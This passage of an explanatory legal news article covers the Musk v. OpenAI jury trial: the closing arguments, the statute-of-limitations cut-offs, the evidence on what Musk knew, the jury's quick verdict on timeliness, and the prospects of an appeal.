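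Sarah Eddy, who spoke first for OpenAI, said no document and no other witness supported Musk's claim that his donations came with "strings". The jury had already seen recorded testimony from Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, who said he had not heard of any conditions, KTVU reported.

She then told jurors that Musk "wanted dominion over AGI" and reminded them of the testimony about his children inheriting OpenAI. She said the other founders had refused to give control to "any one person, especially Elon Musk". She also asked why Musk had launched xAI as a for-profit if he truly believed that AGI needed an open-source nonprofit.

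Both sides told the jury that AGI would be dangerous if it had a single owner. Molo recalled Musk's long-standing fear of one owner controlling superhuman AI, and Eddy said Musk had wanted to be that owner.

Savitt finished for OpenAI. He acknowledged that directors had said harsh things about Altman in 2023 and that the company had problems to fix, but suggested that these were not about safety. He also pointed out that his clients had come to court to hear the closings and Musk had not. Musk was in China with President Trump.

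Russell Cohen, a lawyer for Microsoft, said the company had never found any conditions on Musk's gifts "because they do not exist". He ended on the deadline, asking jurors to "remember the tweet" when they deliberated. In that September 2020 post, Musk had said that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI.

### Counting back from the lawsuit

Under the judge's instructions, the time limit for suing started to run when Musk knew, or should have known, that he had a claim, which was not necessarily when OpenAI did something wrong. Under the "should have known" standard, a person with good reason to suspect wrongdoing has to look into it, and can't delay the deadline by choosing not to.

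To find the cut-off for each claim, one counts back from the day Musk brought it:

- **Breach of charitable trust:** Musk sued on 5 August 2024 and had three years, so the cut-off was 5 August 2021.
- **Unjust enrichment:** he sued on the same day but had two years, so the cut-off was 5 August 2022.
- **Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft:** he added Microsoft on 14 November 2024 and had three years, so the cut-off was 14 November 2021.

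Musk had three years to sue from the date he first had reason to know of a breach of trust. If that date was 1 August 2021, the deadline would have been 1 August 2024, and he would have sued four days late. If it was 1 September 2021, he would have sued almost a month before the deadline.

These dates come from Local News Matters, which went through the judge's instructions. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) instead gives August 2021 for both claims against OpenAI. The difference does not matter, because none of the main events happened between August 2021 and August 2022.

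| Date | Event | Relative to all three cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| August and September 2017 | The founders negotiate over a for-profit company | Before |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its for-profit subsidiary | Before |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion | Before |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last contribution, and posts that Microsoft has "captured" OpenAI | Before |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests another $2 billion | Before |
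| Late 2022 | Musk learns of Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment | After |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest the $10 billion | After |

Musk therefore needed the jury to believe that, before August 2021, he had no claim he should have noticed. Counting from the state court suit he filed in February 2024 and later withdrew would hardly have helped him. It would have moved the three-year cut-off back to the end of February 2021, just before Microsoft's second investment, but Musk said he had no objection to that investment.

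### What did Musk know before August 2021?

According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk made two alternative arguments that he had sued in time. One was that nobody had broken the trust until the 2023 Microsoft deal, and the other was that somebody had broken it earlier without his knowing.

Musk testified that the 2019 subsidiary had not worried him because it capped investors' returns, which he thought was acceptable for a nonprofit. The $10 billion deal did worry him, because he reasoned that Microsoft would not invest that much unless it expected a large financial return, according to Finet, in *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*. In his closing argument, Molo called the deal a "horse of a different color" because of its size and the rights it gave Microsoft to OpenAI's technology.

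The profit caps don't fit this account very well. Microsoft could earn up to 20 times its 2019 investment but initially only six times the $10 billion it invested in 2023. The later cap would have needed about seven annual increases of 20 percent to reach the earlier one. The Daily Journal reported that the 2023 deal removed the caps, but the figures in the judge's January ruling show that it still had one. The 2023 deal was bigger in dollars, and Musk could fairly object to the technology rights. But if he objected to uncapped profit, he had at least as much reason to complain in 2019.

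Musk may not have known at the time how high the 2019 cap was, or how much of the nonprofit's property had moved to the subsidiary. Gonzalez Rogers had found no evidence that Altman told him either fact. This was Musk's best argument on timing. A donor who hears that profits are capped might reasonably assume the cap is low.

But Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement, and Musk could have asked about it. According to a Reuters headline during the trial, Musk also had not read the "fine print" on the for-profit pivot. That helps show that he didn't know, but it does little to show that he couldn't have been expected to know.

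OpenAI's best evidence came from 2020. In September, eleven months before the first cut-off, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and Musk posted publicly that this seemed like "the opposite of open". He had named open source as one of his two conditions. OpenAI had also removed the words "open source" from its certificate that April.

OpenAI's lawyers asked Musk why he hadn't sued then. He said Altman had reassured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Altman's honesty mattered to the deadline here because a plaintiff can sometimes excuse a delay by showing that the other side misled him into waiting. But the reassurance Musk described was about nonprofit status and did not address his complaint about openness.

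The post hurt Musk even more in his claim against Microsoft. He said Microsoft had done nothing objectionable until 2023, but he had already described OpenAI as "captured" by it, which made it hard to argue that he had no reason to investigate Microsoft sooner. More charitably, the post could be read as a careless complaint about OpenAI's dependence on a big partner.

### Evidence with two uses

Much of the evidence that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI also suggested that he had known what was going on, so OpenAI's lawyers could use a single email to make both points to the jury. He took part in the 2017 talks, so he knew that his partners were seriously considering a for-profit company. After he left the board, Zilis kept him informed, including about plans for a for-profit.

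But the 2017 talks failed and the founders kept the nonprofit, so knowing about the plan didn't mean knowing that someone had carried it out. Nobody could have sued for breach of trust over a proposal they had all dropped. The evidence from 2019 and 2020 is much stronger on timing.

The 2017 evidence even helped Musk somewhat. If he had been willing to accept a for-profit arm, as OpenAI insisted, he had less reason to be alarmed when one appeared in 2019. But Eddy showed jurors exhibits in which Musk had not objected to raising as much as $10 billion, which made it harder for him to say that the size of Microsoft's investment had alerted him to a problem.

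The defendants had to be careful too. Local News Matters pointed out that they were arguing both that Musk had known of his claims for years and that he had no claims, because they had done nothing wrong. This was not a contradiction, since lawyers may argue in the alternative. Their argument was that if the 2019 subsidiary broke a trust, Musk should have seen it then, and that otherwise he had nothing to sue about.

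Musk could still argue that the real breach came in 2023. Eddy answered that any trust had ended in September 2020, when Musk's contributions stopped. Law360 reported that the defendants also said OpenAI had spent his money years before the cut-off, which would mean that none was left to misuse by 2023. That reasoning leaves out Musk's argument that his donations had helped build technology the charity still owned. But it was hard for him to identify a breach that was recent enough for his suit to look timely and early enough to connect to his gifts.

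### Satya Nadella's testimony

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified on 11 May that Musk had never contacted him to say that Microsoft's investments violated any special terms or commitments. Nadella also said the funding had been commercial from the beginning, not charity (Quartz, 2026). Microsoft had given OpenAI cheap computing early on and expected promotional benefits in return.

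Musk's silence helped Microsoft mainly on a different issue, whether it had knowingly assisted a breach. A company can't easily know about conditions that a donor never mentions to it. Microsoft hadn't asked Musk about them either. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, conceded that he had never spoken to Musk, though he had once wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its plans.

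Nadella's testimony is ambiguous on whether Musk sued too late. Perhaps Musk didn't complain because he had set no conditions, or because he saw nothing wrong before late 2022, as he told the jury. His silence after that is harder to explain, because by then he was angry enough to accuse Altman of a "bait and switch". Nadella's remark about commercial motives hurt Musk's case more, because if Microsoft had been open since 2019 about wanting a return, Musk had less excuse for not discovering it until 2022.

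### Eight questions, two answers

The jury of six women and three men began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday, 18 May. Meanwhile, Gonzalez Rogers began hearing evidence on remedies. Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, had been testifying for about an hour when the courtroom deputy handed the judge a note at 10:23. She announced that the jury had reached a verdict, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

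The jurors agreed unanimously in under two hours. This was quick for a case with 11 days of testimony and hundreds of exhibits, but they only had to decide whether the claims were filed too late. *Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call* (Swift, 2026) reports that three of the verdict form's eight questions concerned the statute of limitations. According to Chakraborty, the jurors answered yes to Question 1, on whether the charitable trust claim was too late, and yes to Question 3, which asked the same about unjust enrichment. The form's instructions then directed them to skip to the signature line.

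| Subject of the question | Jury's answer |
|---|---|
| Was the charitable trust claim too late? | Yes |
| Did Musk prove that Altman, Brockman or the Foundation breached a charitable trust? | None |
| Was the unjust enrichment claim too late? | Yes |
| Did Musk prove that Altman, Brockman, the Foundation or OpenAI Group PBC unjustly enriched themselves? | None |
| Was the claim against Microsoft too late? | None |
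| Did Musk prove that Microsoft aided and abetted a breach? | None |
| Did Musk delay unreasonably and so harm the defendants (laches)? | None |
| Did Musk have unclean hands? | None |

The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. It also made no finding about Altman's honesty, OpenAI's safety record or Musk's wish for control, which together took up most of the trial.

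Some reports overstate what the jurors decided. Law360 wrote that they had "cleared" OpenAI and its executives. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the charitable trust claim, but Daily Journal wrote that jurors had found for Microsoft on limitations grounds. Finet wrote that jurors had concluded Musk knew before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. The nonprofit still exists, and jurors could have answered yes because he *should* have known. They did not say which event should have alerted him.

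Outsiders had mostly expected Musk to lose. Fortune reporter Jeremy Kahn wrote during the first week that most legal analysts thought the case weak. On the Friday before the verdict, the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi put Musk's chances at 31 and 17 percent, though people had bet only about $1.6 million on the question. When Bay City News gave two chatbots the jury instructions and its own coverage, OpenAI's ChatGPT produced a verdict for Musk and Musk's Grok produced one against him.

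### The judge's decision

Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding as her own and dismissed the claims from the bench. According to Law360, she said she had been ready to do so "on the spot" because a good deal of evidence supported the finding, and she promised a short written ruling.

OpenAI had twice asked the judge to throw the case out as too late, first in a motion to dismiss and then in its motion for summary judgment. Both times she held that the parties disagreed about facts, such as what Musk knew and when, and left those to the jury. A judge can do this even if she thinks a claim is probably too late, as long as she thinks a reasonable jury could find otherwise.

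The evidence reasonably supported the jury's answer. Musk's 2020 post alone gave jurors good reason to think he should have started asking questions by then. They could also have reached the opposite answer, mainly because OpenAI had not told him the size of the cap. But Musk had to persuade them that he was following OpenAI closely enough to object publicly in 2020, yet not closely enough to find out the reasons for what he was objecting to.

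### Technical or substantive?

Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had ruled only on a "calendar technicality". He also wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026).

Savitt told reporters, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one." In his view, the jury had found that Musk held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor, and that Musk's account was "stories, not facts".

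Both men claimed too much. The jurors had to judge what Musk knew from his own posts, messages and testimony, which took more than checking a calendar. But they did not say that anyone had stolen anything, and finding that a claim was late does not imply that it was a good one. They also did not say why Musk had waited or whether his account of the founding was false. Molo was more accurate than either man when he told Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". He added that he thought the evidence on it strongly favoured Musk.

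Musk also attacked Gonzalez Rogers personally, calling her a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). He said she had given "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep the looting quiet for a few years.

Musk lost because the jury thought he had, or should have had, enough information to sue earlier. If people loot a charity so quietly that a donor neither knows nor should know about it, the time limit for the donor to sue doesn't start. California's attorney general can also sue over a charitable trust, and has ten years to do so under section 12596 of the state's Government Code.

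A trial verdict does not bind other courts, so it will not change the law for charities much by itself. The judge's January ruling that donors who give through intermediaries can sue to enforce a trust may be more useful to those courts. Donors who want conditions on a gift should write them down, and if they suspect that a charity has broken them, they should ask questions at once.

The verdict removed a threat to OpenAI's planned stock market listing but did not restore anyone's reputation. James Rubinowitz, who teaches AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, said the worst documents about OpenAI's governance were now permanently public, and that a ruling on limitations "does not unburn what was burned". He also noted that the jury never reached any of the questions the trial was supposed to answer.

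Other scholars quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer saw a problem that a ruling for either side would not have solved. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, called the trial a reminder that a few powerful people and their rivalries still shape how AI develops. Dorothy Lund, a professor at Columbia Law School, said it was odd that companies run by people like Musk and Altman, rather than a government programme, were developing such an important technology.

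### What could an appeal reopen?

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. The Decoder reported in its headline that he was already appealing, but the post it described only announced that he would.

The trial covered three of Musk's claims. The others, including the antitrust claims, were still pending in May, as were OpenAI's counterclaims. A losing party normally has to wait to appeal until the trial court has decided every claim, but the judge can enter judgment early on some claims if she sees no good reason for delay. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said he expected to ask for an early judgment.

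Gonzalez Rogers suggested after the verdict that the appeal would be difficult, because the date when Musk's time ran out was a question of fact. Appeals judges do not hear witnesses, and they overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, not merely because they would have decided differently.

Musk would do better to argue on appeal that the judge made a mistake of law. He could say that she explained the "should have known" test wrongly, or that each new breach started its own limitations period, so his claim over the 2023 deal was on time whatever had happened in 2019. He might also rely on the jury being advisory, which meant the judge still had to make her own findings. If she did little more in her written ruling than cite the jury's answer, the Ninth Circuit could send the case back for a fuller explanation.

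The judge's ban on expert testimony about extinction would be a poor basis for an appeal, since it had no bearing on the deadline. The fraud claims would also be very hard to revive, because Musk dropped them himself.

If Musk won his appeal on the deadline, the appeals court would probably return the case to the trial court to answer the other questions on the verdict form, rather than decide for itself whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. That might not require a new jury. Gonzalez Rogers heard all the evidence, and because the first jury was only advisory, she could decide the rest herself.
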